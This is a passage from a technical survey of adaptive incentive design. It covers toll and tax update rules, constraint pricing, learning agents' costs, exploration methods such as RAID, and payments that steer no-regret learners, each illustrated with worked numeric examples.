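- the sums of aₖ and of βₖ are infinite, so that neither side stops short of its destination
- the sums of their squares are finite, so that the effects of noise and of moving in discrete steps die out
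- βₖ/aₖ goes to zero, so that the agents' lag disappears.

For example, if the agents' step aₖ is k^(−0.6) and the designer's step βₖ is k^(−0.9), the designer's step is about 1/8 of the agents' step after 1,000 rounds and about 1/63 after a million.

These conditions restrict the agents' steps as well as the designer's. This is reasonable for devices an engineer has programmed, but drivers have no reason to react more and more slowly on a schedule.

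Separating the timescales slows the designer's progress towards the optimum. In their oscillator game, Vasileiou and colleagues varied how quickly βₖ/aₖ fell. The agents' lag distorted the incentives more when the ratio fell slowly, but when it fell quickly the incentives were further from the optimum at the end of the run, because the designer's steps had become too small. According to the 2022 version of the externality paper, slow changes also have a practical advantage, because frequent changes could destabilise a large system and discourage people from taking part.

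### Marginal-cost tolls

On a road with traffic f and delay ℓ(f), one more vehicle delays each of the others by ℓ′(f), so its externality is f · ℓ′(f). Maheshwari and colleagues apply their rule to each road separately:

new toll = (1 − β) · old toll + β · f · ℓ′(f).

The authority needs a traffic count and the slope of the delay function at the current traffic level, but not drivers' destinations or routes.

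They compare the externality rule with following the slope of total delay on two identical parallel roads. One unit of traffic splits between the roads, and the delay on each equals its traffic. Total delay is lowest when the tolls are equal, but small toll changes don't affect it when the tolls differ by more than 1, because everyone then takes the road with the lower toll. An authority that follows the slope from tolls of 3 and 0 therefore never changes them. Under the externality rule with β = 0.5, the empty road's toll falls to 1.5 and the other road's rises to 0.5. After the next update, both tolls are 0.75 and the traffic splits evenly. Both tolls then approach 0.5.

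For general networks, Maheshwari and colleagues prove only local convergence, which requires the tolls and traffic to start close enough to the optimum and the steps to be small enough. They also assume that, at the optimal tolls, every route tied for the lowest total cost carries some traffic. Otherwise, a small change in tolls could bring an unused route into use and change the flows abruptly.

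*Dynamic Tolling for Inducing Socially Optimal Traffic Loads* (Maheshwari, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) gives a stronger result for parallel roads. In its model, a random number of vehicles arrive in each time step, and a random share of the traffic leaves each road. Drivers usually, but not always, choose the cheaper road. The authority uses the toll update above with a constant step size a. Because the step size doesn't shrink and the traffic stays random, the tolls keep fluctuating. The expected squared error in traffic and tolls ends up of order r + a/r, where r is the average share of traffic that leaves per time step.

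If r is 0.01, a toll step of 0.0001 makes both terms equal to 0.01. A smaller step could at most halve the bound, and it would slow the tolls, which already need roughly 10,000 steps to close most of a gap. The traffic pattern at the centre of these fluctuations is slightly more even than the one with the lowest total delay, because some drivers choose the more expensive road. This difference vanishes as drivers become more sensitive to cost.

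These results assume that drivers react to current costs. *Patient Learning in Endogenous Environments* (Fudenberg and He, 2026) studies drivers who learn the delays from their own trips. It shows that fixed marginal-cost tolls also approach efficiency as these drivers become more patient and longer-lived, provided that average delays are linear in traffic plus a constant.

### Raising the price of whatever is overloaded

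A designer may not have a social cost to minimise, or may not see what individual agents do. *Online Learning for Load Balancing of Unknown Monotone Resource Allocation Games* (Bistritz and Bambos, 2021) studies a manager who sees only the total load on each resource and wants each load to reach a target. The manager adjusts the price of each resource while the players follow gradient play. The expected squared distance from an equilibrium with the target loads goes to zero. The paper includes simulations of electricity demand and of transmission power in wireless networks.

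Chandak and colleagues extend the method to any set of linear constraints that the agents can satisfy without any of them being at a limit. They write the constraints as Ax = ℓ\*, where Ax is a list of weighted totals of the agents' actions and ℓ\* contains the targets. Each constraint has a price α, and the manager sets

new α = α + ε · (Ax − ℓ\*).

The manager broadcasts one price per constraint, however many agents there are. Each agent pays that price in proportion to its own weight in the constraint, so it needs to know only its own weights. In a wireless network, for example, the manager might measure interference at a receiver, and nearby transmitters would have larger weights because they contribute more interference. At a price of α, a transmitter with a weight of 0.3 would pay 0.3α per unit of power.

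Suppose the manager of the two-firm game wants a total use of 1 and sees only the total. With ε = 0.75, the price again rises from 0 to 0.75, 1.125 and then 1.3125. Both firms again end up at 0.5, but only because they are identical. If firm 2 valued use slightly more, with 3.3 in place of 3 in its cost, the price would settle at 1.65 and the firms at 0.35 and 0.65. The total would still be 1, but the social cost would be 0.045, which separate taxes could reduce to zero.

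Constraint pricing can also minimise a social cost if that cost is quadratic. The cost's slope is then linear in the actions, so the manager can require the slope to equal zero as the constraint. For the social cost in the two-firm game, this gives the social-gradient rule again, with a different step size. The proof by Chandak and colleagues allows agents to reach their limits along the way, so in this case the manager can start anywhere without knowing a safe region. Chandak and colleagues simulated both a quadratic social cost and load balancing.

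They prove that the constraint violation goes to zero with probability 1, even when agents know their own marginal costs only with random errors, as long as the errors average out to zero. If the agents' steps are ηₜ and the manager's are εₜ, the expected squared violation after t rounds is at most proportional to

ηₜ + 1/(t·εₜ).

Larger steps by the manager would reduce the second term, but the proof requires εₜ²/ηₜ³ to go to zero so that the agents can keep up with the changing incentives. It also requires ηₜ to shrink faster than t^(−1/2) so that the noise averages out. The best allowed choice is close to ηₜ = t^(−1/2) and εₜ = t^(−3/4), which gives a bound of almost t^(−1/4).

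The bound is on the squared violation, so the typical violation shrinks slowly, like t^(−1/8), and halving it takes 256 times as many rounds. The squared violations sum to order T^(3/4) over T rounds, which would be the regret of a manager whose loss is the squared violation.

The rate is slow because the agents' actions have limits. Without limits, and with suitable constraints, each correction would bring the price closer to its correct value by at least a fixed proportion, and the squared violation would shrink like 1/t. With limits, corrections may not bring two different prices any closer together. In the two-firm game, for example, neither firm uses the facility at a price of 4 or 5, so a correction lowers both prices by the same amount. The best known rate for updates of this kind is t^(−1/3), even with only one timescale. But these are upper bounds, and the two-firm example shows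 that convergence can be much faster while the agents stay away from their limits.

### Tolls for roads with limited capacity

*Online Learning for Traffic Routing under Unknown Preferences* (Jalota, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) bounds regret directly. In its model, each road has a fixed travel time and a capacity. Drivers differ in destination and in how much they would pay to save an hour, and both are random each day. A driver can stay at home at a known maximum cost. The authority wants to minimise the total cost of travel time and of staying at home, while keeping traffic within capacity.

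The authority sees only the traffic x on each road and knows the capacities c. It starts with no tolls and sets

new toll = old toll + γ · (x − c),

or zero if this would be negative. This has the same form as the inner search of Roth and colleagues, with the capacity as the target. In this model, meeting the capacity constraints also minimises the total cost, provided that roads with spare capacity are free. Travel times are fixed, so drivers don't slow each other down, and the only thing wrong with their untolled choices is that too many of them may want the same road.

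Jalota and colleagues prove that regret and excess traffic both grow no faster than √T. Each day's excess x − c raises the toll by γ times that amount, so the total excess over T days is at most the final toll divided by γ. Tolls can't grow without limit, because drivers stay at home when a trip costs too much, so the total excess is at most proportional to 1/γ. The regret bound grows like γT, since a larger γ makes the tolls fluctuate more around their best values. Setting γ = 1/√T makes both bounds proportional to √T.

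The regret bound over T days is ½ · m · (n + c)² · √T for m roads, n drivers and a largest capacity of c, so the constant multiplying √T can be large. With one road of capacity 100 and 200 drivers who each lose at most $10 by staying at home, regret can't exceed $2,000 a day even without the bound. The bound improves on that limit only after about 500 days.

The authority must also look at regret and excess traffic together, because if it charges nothing, everyone takes their fastest route and regret is zero or negative, even though some roads may be far over capacity. Jalota and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee regret below order √T, but their proof covers only algorithms that respect total capacity. Their measure of excess traffic is lenient because days under capacity offset days over it. A road that is 100 vehicles over capacity one day and 100 under the next counts as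 having no excess.

They tested the method in a simulation of the Sioux Falls network, with drivers who valued their time at between about $5 and $100 an hour. They compared it with two sets of fixed tolls calculated from average values of time, and with a simple rule that raises or lowers each toll by $0.10 a day depending on whether the road is over or under capacity. Over long periods, their method had lower regret and less excess traffic than all three. The $0.10 rule came close, with slightly higher regret and traffic 8% over capacity, which suggests that an authority could do nearly as well with only that information about each road. Most roads were free, and the average toll was about $0.75.

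In the test of the theoretical bounds, regret was negative because drivers exceeded the capacities. This would probably not happen on real roads, where traffic above capacity slows everyone down. Fixed travel times also make the problem easier because a driver's best route doesn't depend on what other drivers do, so traffic settles immediately after each toll change. The √T bound therefore doesn't include convergence time.

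### Welfare or a constraint

The main differences between the rules are as follows:

| Rule | What the designer sees | What it must also know | Result | Proven speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social gradient | Each agent's action | Slope of the social cost; a safe region if agents are still adjusting | Lowest social cost | None |
| Externality | Each agent's action and marginal cost, or traffic on each road | Slope of the social cost, or of the delays | Lowest social cost | None in general |
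| Constraint pricing | How far weighted totals are from target | Targets and weights | Targets met | Squared violation of almost t^(−1/4) |
| Capacity tolls | Traffic on each road | Capacities | Capacities met on average, at close to the lowest cost | Regret and excess of order √T |

The first two rules minimise social cost, but they need either individual actions or information about marginal costs. The other two need only totals, but they lead to a good outcome only if somebody has chosen good targets. Barman and colleagues showed that an authority can't work out the best traffic pattern from flows alone when delays depend on traffic. Marginal-cost tolls avoid this problem because the authority also knows the slopes of the delay functions, and capacity tolls avoid it by assuming that travel times are fixed. An authority that has only traffic counts and can't assume fixed travel times can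 still impose a target, but it will need another measurement to find out whether the target is good.

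## Learning agents' costs while steering them

With a feedback rule, the designer adjusts the taxes without estimating the agents' costs, so it has to start over whenever the target changes. A designer that sees individual actions can instead estimate those costs and use them to calculate the right taxes for any target.

### Reading costs from responses

Each equilibrium the designer observes gives one equation about the costs of every agent that is free to raise or lower its action, because such an agent's marginal cost plus tax is zero.

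Suppose the designer of the two-firm game knows that firm 1's untaxed marginal cost has the form ax₁ + bx₂ − c, but doesn't know a, b or c. It tries three pairs of taxes:

| Taxes | Response | Equation for firm 1 |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1, 1) | a + b − c = 0 |
| (0.3, 0) | (0.8, 1.1) | 0.8a + 1.1b − c = −0.3 |
| (0, 0.3) | (1.1, 0.8) | 1.1a + 0.8b − c = 0 |

The first and third equations give 0.1a = 0.2b, so a is 2b and c is 3b. The second then becomes −0.3b = −0.3, so firm 1's true coefficients are a = 2, b = 1 and c = 3. The same three responses give firm 2's coefficients. The designer can then calculate the correct tax of 1.5 for each firm and charge it from the fourth round on.

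The three experiments have a total social cost of 1.4. With the social gradient, the total would be only 0.67 at the ideal step size of 0.75, but 3.9 at a step size of 0.1. Estimation doesn't require choosing a step size, and the designer can reuse the results. If the target changes to (0.8, 0.4), the designer can calculate the new taxes, 1 and 1.4, without further experiments.

A designer can learn from an agent's responses only the part of the agent's cost that depends on the agent's own action. If firm 2's use also caused firm 1 damage of 5x₂, firm 1 would behave the same way, because it doesn't choose x₂. To minimise the firms' total costs, the designer would therefore need other information, just as a road authority can't work out the best flow from traffic counts alone.

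The equation also fails when an agent is at a limit. With taxes of 4, both firms use nothing, and each has a marginal cost, including the tax, of −3 + 4 = 1, so they would reduce their use further if they could. A designer who assumed that this marginal cost was zero would conclude that c is 4, but their response shows only that c is at most 4.

Measuring a response too early also distorts the estimates. If the firms follow gradient play with a step size of 0.1, a designer who taxes firm 1 at 0.3 and measures the response after one round would estimate a as 10 instead of 2.

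### Why the incentives have to keep varying

Ratliff and Fiez built an adaptive method on these equations. The designer assumes that each agent's cost is a weighted sum of known functions, such as x₁² and x₁x₂, and learns the weights. After each response, the designer calculates the tax its current weights imply at that point and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the difference between that tax and the one it issued. It also rules out weights under which an agent's cost would curve downwards at a point where the agent settled. It then issues incentives that would make the target an equilibrium if the estimated costs were correct. If the agents are still adjusting, the designer must also know the form of their update rule.

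Without noise, the gap between the implied and actual taxes goes to zero, but the weights may still be wrong, because once the agents reach the target, the designer sees the same equation every round. At (0.5, 0.5) with taxes of 1.5, that equation is 0.5a + 0.5b − c = −1.5. The true coefficients satisfy it, but so do a = 1, b = 0 and c = 2, which describe firms that don't crowd each other. A designer who believed those values would charge the right taxes for the current target. But for a target of (0.8, 0.4), the designer would charge 1.2 and 1.6, and the firms would settle at about (0.73, 0.33).

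To guarantee that the weights converge, Ratliff and Fiez require persistence of excitation, which means the responses must keep varying enough to reveal every unknown weight. If ξ is the list of the known functions' slopes at a response, their condition is that ξξᵀ − κI has no negative eigenvalues in any round, for some fixed κ > 0, where I is the identity matrix. The weights then converge exponentially fast. Taken literally, this condition can hold only if each agent has a single unknown weight, because an agent who chooses one number provides only one equation per round. Control theorists usually apply the condition to the sum of ξξᵀ over a window of several rounds, which allows more unknowns.

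Even in that form, the condition requires the designer to keep experimenting forever, which adds to its losses every round. If the designer of the two-firm game keeps varying one tax by 0.3 around its best value, it loses 0.05 a round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. The designer also can't easily check the condition beforehand, since the variation in the responses depends on the costs it is trying to learn.

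Two simulations by Ratliff and Fiez show that the condition matters in practice. In a game between two coupled oscillators, each player had one unknown weight, and one of the two estimates appeared not to converge, which Ratliff and Fiez attribute to a loss of excitation. Adding a penalty on large incentives restored convergence, but with the smaller incentives the game had a second stable equilibrium away from the target.

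In the other simulation, two firms competed on price, and a regulator wanted to steer their prices to 5 and 7. The prices reached these targets almost immediately, but estimating the firms' revenue functions took much longer. Larger random swings in economic conditions sped up the estimation because they made the prices more informative.

Ratliff and Fiez prove that when the observations are noisy, the average squared prediction error approaches the noise variance. They leave open whether the weights converge to their true values.

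### Exploring only when the estimates need it

A designer can avoid endless experiments by exploring less and less often. Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *Adaptive Incentive Design with Minimized Regret*, proposed switching between random incentives, which provide the excitation, and incentives based on the current estimates. They proved that the average regret goes to zero in games with quadratic costs, but they did not prove how fast.

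In the full version, Vasileiou and colleagues call the method RAID, for no-regret adaptive incentive design. It assumes that the game is strongly monotone, possibly after giving the agents different weights, and that each agent's marginal cost is a polynomial in everyone's actions. With n agents and polynomials of degree d, each agent has (n + d)!/(n! d!) unknown coefficients. For degree 2, that is 10 coefficients with three agents and 66 with ten. Each response provides one equation per agent, so the designer needs at least as many informative responses as each agent has coefficients.

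In every round, the designer does the following:

1. It tests whether the responses so far determine the coefficients accurately enough.
2. If they don't, it explores. It draws each agent's tax at random from a normal distribution with mean zero and observes the response. If no agent is at a limit, it updates the coefficients by least squares, choosing those that minimise the sum of (estimated marginal cost + recorded tax)² over all such responses.
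3. If they do, it charges each agent the negative of its estimated marginal cost at the target, and leaves the estimates unchanged.

The test uses a matrix S. For each informative response, the designer lists the values of all the terms in the polynomial, such as 1, x₁ and x₂, and multiplies this list by its transpose. S is the inverse of the sum of these products. Its trace, the sum of its diagonal entries, times the variance of the noise is roughly the expected squared error in one agent's coefficients. The designer explores when

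trace(S) > 1/(t^γ · log t),

where t is the round number and γ is a setting between ½ and 1. The threshold falls over time, so the designer has to keep exploring, but less and less often.

In the two-firm game, the three experiments with taxes of 0.3 give a trace of 872. If the recorded taxes had noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the typical combined error in a, b and c would be about 0.30. Raising the taxes to 1.2 would reduce the trace to 48 and the error to 0.07, but it would increase the total social cost of the three rounds from 1.4 to 2.3.

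Very large taxes are less useful because they push agents to their limits. The designer doesn't know in advance which taxes will do this, but it can see when it has happened and discard the response. In the two-firm game, normally distributed taxes with a variance of 10, as in the RAID simulations, would leave both firms away from their limits only about one time in six. A variance of 1 would raise this to about three times in four, but the responses would be closer together. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that normal taxes of any variance eventually provide enough information, because some always fall in the informative region.

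The noise in this version of RAID is unusual because it affects only the record of the taxes used for estimation, as might happen if a separate statistical agency made the estimates. If the designer used its own exact record, three suitable responses would be enough in the two-firm game, and the designer would never need to explore again. The long exploration makes more sense when the noise affects the agents' choices, a case RAID handles differently.

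### How much exploration costs

Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the number of exploratory rounds up to round t is of order t^γ log t. The squared error in the coefficients is then of order t^(−γ). Each exploratory round adds a roughly constant amount to the squared regret, so exploration adds about t^γ log t. The remaining rounds add about t^(1−γ), because their losses shrink along with the errors. With γ = ½, the squared error is O(t^(−0.5)) and the squared regret is O(t^0.5 log t).

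If all constants are 1, the designer explores in about 100 × 9.21 = 921 of the first 10,000 rounds, or 9%. Over a million rounds, it explores in about 13,800, or 1.4%. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) gives an earlier version that requires γ to be at least ⅔, which would raise the 921 rounds to about 4,300. That version covers only agents whose costs don't depend on each other, such as households that each plan their own electricity use. The designer can then test each agent separately, exploring with one while steering the others.

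The constants can be far from 1. In the two-firm game with a variance of 10, the trace after N exploratory rounds is about 90/N. To pass the test in round 10,000, the designer would need about 90 × 921 ≈ 83,000 exploratory rounds, so it would still be exploring every round. With the test as written, it would explore for more than a million rounds before charging taxes based on its estimates. This is far more than it needs. With a noise variance of 0.1, as in the RAID simulations, the typical combined error in a firm's three coefficients would fall to about 0.1 after 1,000 exploratory rounds. The designer could multiply the threshold by a constant without changing the rates, but the theory doesn't determine which constant to use.

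Because this regret adds up squared losses, a designer who loses 0.01 in each of 10,000 rounds has an ordinary regret of 100 but a squared regret of only 1. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how far apart the two can be:

ordinary regret ≤ √(T × squared regret).

In this example, both sides are 100. For RAID, a squared regret of order √T log T gives an ordinary regret of at most order T^(3/4) · √(log T). With constants of 1, this bound is about 3,000 for 10,000 rounds.

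Ordinary regret is lower if the social cost is smooth around an interior minimum. Its slope is zero there, so a small miss raises the social cost in proportion to the squared distance from the target. In their proof, Vasileiou and colleagues show that these squared distances add up to order √T log T. In the two-firm game, the social cost is exactly the squared distance from the target, so ordinary regret has this lower rate. The T^(3/4) rate remains relevant if the social cost has a kink at the target, for example because it includes the absolute distance.

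RAID learns every coefficient. This is more than the designer needs for a single fixed target, because the correct taxes depend only on the marginal costs at that target. The extra knowledge is useful mainly if the target is likely to change.

### When noise affects the agents' choices

Agents may face shocks that the designer can't see, such as a change in their costs on a particular day. They then respond to p + v, where p is the tax and v is the shock. Ordinary least squares then gives the wrong answer, no matter how much data the designer has.

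Take a single firm whose marginal cost, including the tax and the shock, is 2x − 3 + p + v. Away from its limits, it settles at x = (3 − p − v)/2. The designer estimates the coefficient 2 by regressing −p on x. In a large sample, the result is

2 · Var(p) / (Var(p) + Var(v)),

which is 1.6 if the shocks have a quarter of the variance of the taxes. The shocks add movement in x that has nothing to do with the tax, so the firm appears more responsive to taxes than it is.

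Vasileiou and colleagues solve this by issuing each exploratory incentive three times. The first two responses, x′ and x″, have independent shocks, so only the tax can make them move together. The designer divides the covariance of −p and x″ by the covariance of x′ and x″. In the example, this gives (Var(p)/2) / (Var(p)/4) = 2, the correct coefficient. Economists call this an instrumental-variable estimate because one response serves as an instrument for the other.

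The designer keeps the data only if the third response is far enough from the limits that the other two responses must be away from the limits too. Basing this decision on either of the first two responses would introduce a new bias, because the designer would tend to keep rounds with particular shocks.

With this change, RAID has the same rates as before. Regret now compares the designer's result with what the best tax would have achieved under the same shock, so the designer isn't penalised for bad luck. The shocks must be bounded, average to zero, and be small relative to the range of actions.

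They must also be independent across the three repetitions, which may be difficult to ensure. If a road authority tries the same toll on three consecutive days of bad weather, the same shock affects all three responses and the bias remains. Vasileiou and colleagues also list errors in the cost model as one source of this noise, but repetition can't remove them because a model error is the same each time the agents face the same incentive.

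### Simulations and wrong cost models

The main simulations by Vasileiou and colleagues had three agents, each choosing an action between −1 and 1. The designer had to learn ten coefficients for each agent and steer all three to 0.5. The errors and the regret fell at the predicted rates both in ten runs with noisy tax records and in ten runs with shocks to the agents' choices. These results support the theorems, but in both tests the designer's polynomials could represent the true costs exactly.

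The earlier version for independent agents includes 100 runs with similar results. In separate single runs, Vasileiou and colleagues varied the size of the random taxes. With a variance of 0.5, information accumulated so slowly that the average regret hardly fell during the simulation. They conclude that the designer should choose the variance and γ to suit the number of rounds available, and that this would require a finite-time analysis, which they leave to future work.

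In a further test, the designer used the wrong kind of model, approximating the marginal costs of two coupled oscillators with cubic polynomials when they were made up of sine functions. The error in the taxes fell at first and then levelled off above zero. The RAID guarantee does not apply when the model is wrong in this way, and a constant error in the taxes usually means a constant loss per round, so regret grows in proportion to T.

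For example, suppose a single firm's marginal cost is x² + x − 3, but the designer fits a straight line to responses spread evenly between 0 and 2. Using the best-fitting line, 3x − 3.67, the designer would charge 2.17 for a target of 0.5 instead of the correct 2.25, and the firm would use 0.54. This adds 0.0017 to the social cost in every round, or about 17 over 10,000 rounds. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the line already fits the whole range as well as a line can.

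The designer could see that the firm was missing the target, but RAID updates its estimates only from exploration rounds. Ratliff and Fiez's method updates its estimates in every round. In their price-competition game, the regulator brought prices to their targets even though the functions it used didn't include the true ones. In the one-firm example, a line fitted mainly to responses near 0.5 would also give nearly the right tax. In practice, a designer could probably use RAID to find approximate taxes and a feedback rule to remove the remaining error.

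### Costs that depend on a changing state

In the games so far, the agents' actions in one period don't affect their costs in the next. Pollution is different because what a country emits this month stays in the water and affects its neighbours later. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) extend cost learning to this kind of problem in *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*.

The state x, such as the level of pollution in several lakes, follows

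x(t+1) = Ax(t) + B₁u₁(t) + … + B_Lu_L(t),

where uᵢ is the action of agent i and L is the number of agents. Each agent has a preferred state. Its cost is quadratic in the distance from that state and in its own effort. The designer knows the matrices A and Bᵢ, but not the agents' preferences. Time is divided into seasons of several steps. At the start of each season, the designer announces payments that depend linearly on the state and on each agent's actions. The agents then settle on plans for the whole season that form a Nash equilibrium.

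Many different payments lead to the same plans. Zhang and colleagues use this freedom to balance the budget, so that the taxes and subsidies in a season add up to zero. A designer who knew the preferences could achieve both the lowest social cost and a balanced budget in every season.

After each season, the designer sees a noisy record of the states and actions. The noise biases ordinary least squares, much as shocks to the agents' choices do. Zhang and colleagues subtract the part of the least-squares formula that comes from the noise instead of repeating incentives. This avoids extra seasons but requires the designer to know the variance of the noise.

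The designer also doesn't alternate between exploring and using its estimates. In season h, it issues the payments that its estimates recommend plus a random perturbation proportional to h^(−γ). If the state consists of n numbers, the average regret per season after H seasons is of order

(log log H) · H^(−1+4nγ) + H^(−2γ).

The first term comes from errors in the estimated preferences and the second from the perturbations. A larger γ makes the perturbations die out sooner but slows learning. The best choice is γ = 1/(4n + 2), which makes the average (unsquared) regret about H^(−1/(2n+1)). The average budget imbalance is about H^(−1/(4n+2)), which shrinks more slowly.

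These bounds become very weak as the state grows. With two lakes, halving the bound on average regret takes about 32 times as many seasons, and halving the bound on the budget imbalance takes about 1,000 times as many. With ten lakes, halving the regret bound takes about two million times as many. The size of the state matters because the designer can perturb only the payments, and it learns about preferences only after those perturbations have affected the agents' plans and the movement of the state. These are worst-case bounds, so the true rates may be better.

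Zhang and colleagues simulated three countries that pollute two shared bodies of water. Each season had 15 steps, and an international planner paid subsidies to encourage clean-up. They compared their method with one that re-estimated the countries' preferences after every season but didn't add perturbations. Without perturbations, the estimation errors leveled off at a much higher value.

With perturbations, the average regret and the budget imbalance both approached zero. The paper doesn't report either figure for the other method, so the simulation shows that perturbations improve the estimates but not that they lower the social cost. The perturbations also shrank very slowly, with a γ of 0.03 compared with a theoretical best of 0.1, so after 1,000 seasons they would still be at 81% of their original size. Every season started from the same level of pollution, so the simulation didn't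 test the case where one season's pollution carries over into the next, which the theory allows if the state stays bounded.

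## Payments in games with finitely many actions

Slope-based methods rely on small changes in an incentive producing small changes in behaviour, so they fail when agents choose among a few separate options. Suppose a commuter values driving at 0.7 and taking the bus at 0.4, and a city pays people to take the bus. The payment has no effect until it exceeds 0.3, when the commuter switches completely. A designer who compares payments of 0.1 and 0.2 therefore sees no difference. Comparing 0.29 and 0.31 would show the whole switch, but dividing it by 0.02 gives a slope of 50, which doesn't predict the effect of any other payment. The threshold is the useful number, and the commuter's response to each offer shows whether that offer is above or below it.

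### One agent

*Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games* (Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues, 2024) studies a designer facing a single agent with K actions. Each action a gives the agent a fixed value s_a between 0 and 1 and the designer a random reward with average θ_a. The designer knows neither s_a nor θ_a. In each round, the designer offers a payment for one action, and the agent takes the action that is best for it after counting the payment. The designer then sees the agent's action and its own reward.

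The smallest payment that induces action a is the agent's highest value for any action minus s_a. The designer therefore does best by inducing the action with the largest θ_a + s_a, the total value to both sides. Suppose the commuter could also cycle, which it values at 0.1, and the city's average rewards are 0.2 for driving, 0.6 for the bus and 0.8 for cycling. The required payments are 0, 0.3 and 0.6, which leave the city with 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The city should therefore pay the commuter to take the bus, even though its reward before payments is highest for cycling.

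With T rounds available, the method has three steps:

1. For each action, run a binary search of log₂ T rounds, rounded up. Offer the midpoint of the possible range, then keep the lower half if the agent accepts and the upper half if it refuses.
2. Add 1/T to the top of the remaining range, so that the agent strictly prefers the action at that payment.
3. Let any standard bandit algorithm choose the actions from then on. Offer the payment found for the chosen action, and give the algorithm the reward minus the payment.

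For the bus, the offers would be 0.5 (accepted), 0.25 (refused), 0.375 (accepted) and so on. The final payment exceeds the true threshold by at most 2/T, so the total overpayment is at most 2. The search adds regret of order K log T, and the bandit algorithm adds the rest. With UCB, the bandit regret is at most of order √(KT log T), or log T if the best action is clearly better than the others. For three actions and 10,000 rounds, the search takes 42 rounds, so learning the agent's preferences adds little regret compared with learning the designer's own noisy rewards.

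Scheid and colleagues extend the method to actions described by d features, with a different set of actions available each round. The regret is then of order d√T log T, within a logarithmic factor of the best possible.

The agent's action is a full response to the current offer, so the designer never has to wait for it to settle. This depends on the designer facing the same agent every time and on that agent being short-sighted, since an agent that planned ahead could refuse good offers to push the payment up. *Learning to Incentivize in Repeated Principal-Agent Problems with Adversarial Agent Arrivals* (2025) proves that with two types of agent and three actions, a designer who doesn't know how the types respond can be forced into regret proportional to T. In its example, the types arrive at random with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6, and the best payment for action 1 is an unknown number between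 0.7 and 0.71. Because the types break ties differently, any other payment, however close, loses a constant amount per round. Binary search gets within 1/T of the best payment, which is close enough with one agent but not with these two types.

### A promise that costs nothing

With several agents, the right payment for one depends on what the others do. The standard example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters each choose between stag and hare. A stag takes two people to catch, while anyone can catch a hare alone. One hunter's payoffs are:

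| Hunter's choice | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4 | 0 |
| Hare | 3 | 3 |
| Stag, with a promise of 3.1 to a lone stag hunter | 4 | 3.1 |

Without the promise, it is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. Stag is the better choice only if the other hunter chooses it more than three quarters of the time, so two hunters who start with hare have no reason to change.

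With the promise, stag is better whatever the other hunter does. Once both hunt stag, neither is alone, and the designer pays nothing.

Hunters who learn by trial and error will still hunt hare for a while. Suppose they are no-regret agents, each with regret of at most √T over T rounds. A hunter earns at least 0.1 less from hare than from stag in every round, so each hunts hare in at most 10√T rounds. The designer pays a hunter 3.1 only when that hunter hunts stag alone, so it pays each at most 31√T. Over a million rounds, that is at most 31,000 per hunter, or 0.031 a round. Promising 4 instead would lower the limit to 4,000, because hunters would then earn at least 1 less from hare than from stag in each round and would give it up sooner.

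### Steering agents that are still learning

Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, turn this idea into a general method. The target is a Nash equilibrium in which every agent plays one definite action. Payments can't be negative, and utilities lie between 0 and 1. Steering succeeds if two quantities go to zero as T grows:

- the average payment to each agent
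- the directness gap, which for a target of this kind is twice the share of rounds in which somebody departs from it.

The designer observes and pays agents while they are still learning, rather than waiting for them to reach an equilibrium. It assumes only that their regret stays below a known bound R(T).

No fixed total budget, however large, is always enough to steer agents to a better equilibrium. Zhang, Farina and colleagues prove this with a game in which both agents playing A is an equilibrium, and both playing B is a better one. Suppose the budget is 10 and each agent's regret over T rounds can be as high as 2√T. For the first 100 rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with the current payments added. After that, they both play A unless the payments stop it from being an equilibrium, in which case they switch to a combination of actions for which the designer pays them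 more than 0.5 in total. The budget covers this at most 20 times. The agents build up regret only in those rounds, so they stay within their limit, yet they both play A in all but at most 120 rounds.

The average payment can still vanish. In each round, the designer offers every agent the following:

- a payment of 1 if it plays its target action and somebody else doesn't
- a small bonus α whenever it plays its target action.

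The payment of 1 covers anything an agent could lose because others depart from the target. Monderer and Tennenholtz had already shown that this payment is enough to make the target action at least as good as any other, and that nothing is paid once everyone plays it. The bonus makes the target action strictly better, because without it an agent could be indifferent and switch to another action without incurring any regret.

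An agent now loses at least α whenever it departs from its target action, so its regret bound limits how often it departs. With n agents and ε = 4nR(T)/T, the directness gap is at most 2ε/α, and the average payment to each agent is at most α + ε/α. A smaller bonus α costs the designer less when every agent complies, but it allows more departures, which the designer then has to compensate. Setting α = √ε makes both bounds 2√ε, which shrinks like T^(−1/4) if regret grows like √T.

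For two agents with R(T) = √T and a million rounds, the bonus is 0.089. Agents depart from the target in at most 9% of rounds, and the average payment is at most 0.18. Making these bounds ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many rounds. Under the stag hunt promise, the average payment falls faster, like 1/√T, because a hunter who leaves the joint stag hunt loses 1 and needs no bonus to stay.

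The basic result assumes that the designer knows the game, the target and the regret bound, and sees every agent's action. The payment rule uses only the target and the range of utilities. The designer needs to know the rest of the game to be sure that the target is an equilibrium, since otherwise it might have to pay agents forever to keep them playing the target. The theorem covers only the rounds in which payments are offered, not what happens afterward.

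Some equilibria require agents to randomise. Zhang, Farina and colleagues give a game whose best equilibrium is one of these and prove that payments alone can't steer agents to it. If the designer can also send private recommendations, the guarantees for equilibria in which each agent plays a definite action extend to a much wider class of equilibria.

Games with several moves are harder to steer if the designer sees only the moves that agents make, and not what they would have done in situations that never arose. In one version of the stag hunt with n agents, there are only rare situations in which the designer can reward a lone stag hunter without also paying everyone in the good equilibrium. The payment in those situations has to be about n/2 to outweigh the benefit of hunting hare, so no fixed cap on payments works for every such game. If the cap can grow like T^(1/8), steering is possible,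 and both bounds shrink like T^(−1/8).

### Using payments to reveal utilities

A designer who doesn't know the agents' utilities can use payments to measure them. In the stag hunt, it could pay the second hunter enough to hunt hare whatever the first hunter does, then search for the payment that makes the first hunter switch to stag. That payment is 3, which the designer needs to know to design the promise. If it paid the second hunter to hunt stag instead, it would find that the first hunter needs a payment of 1 to switch to hare.

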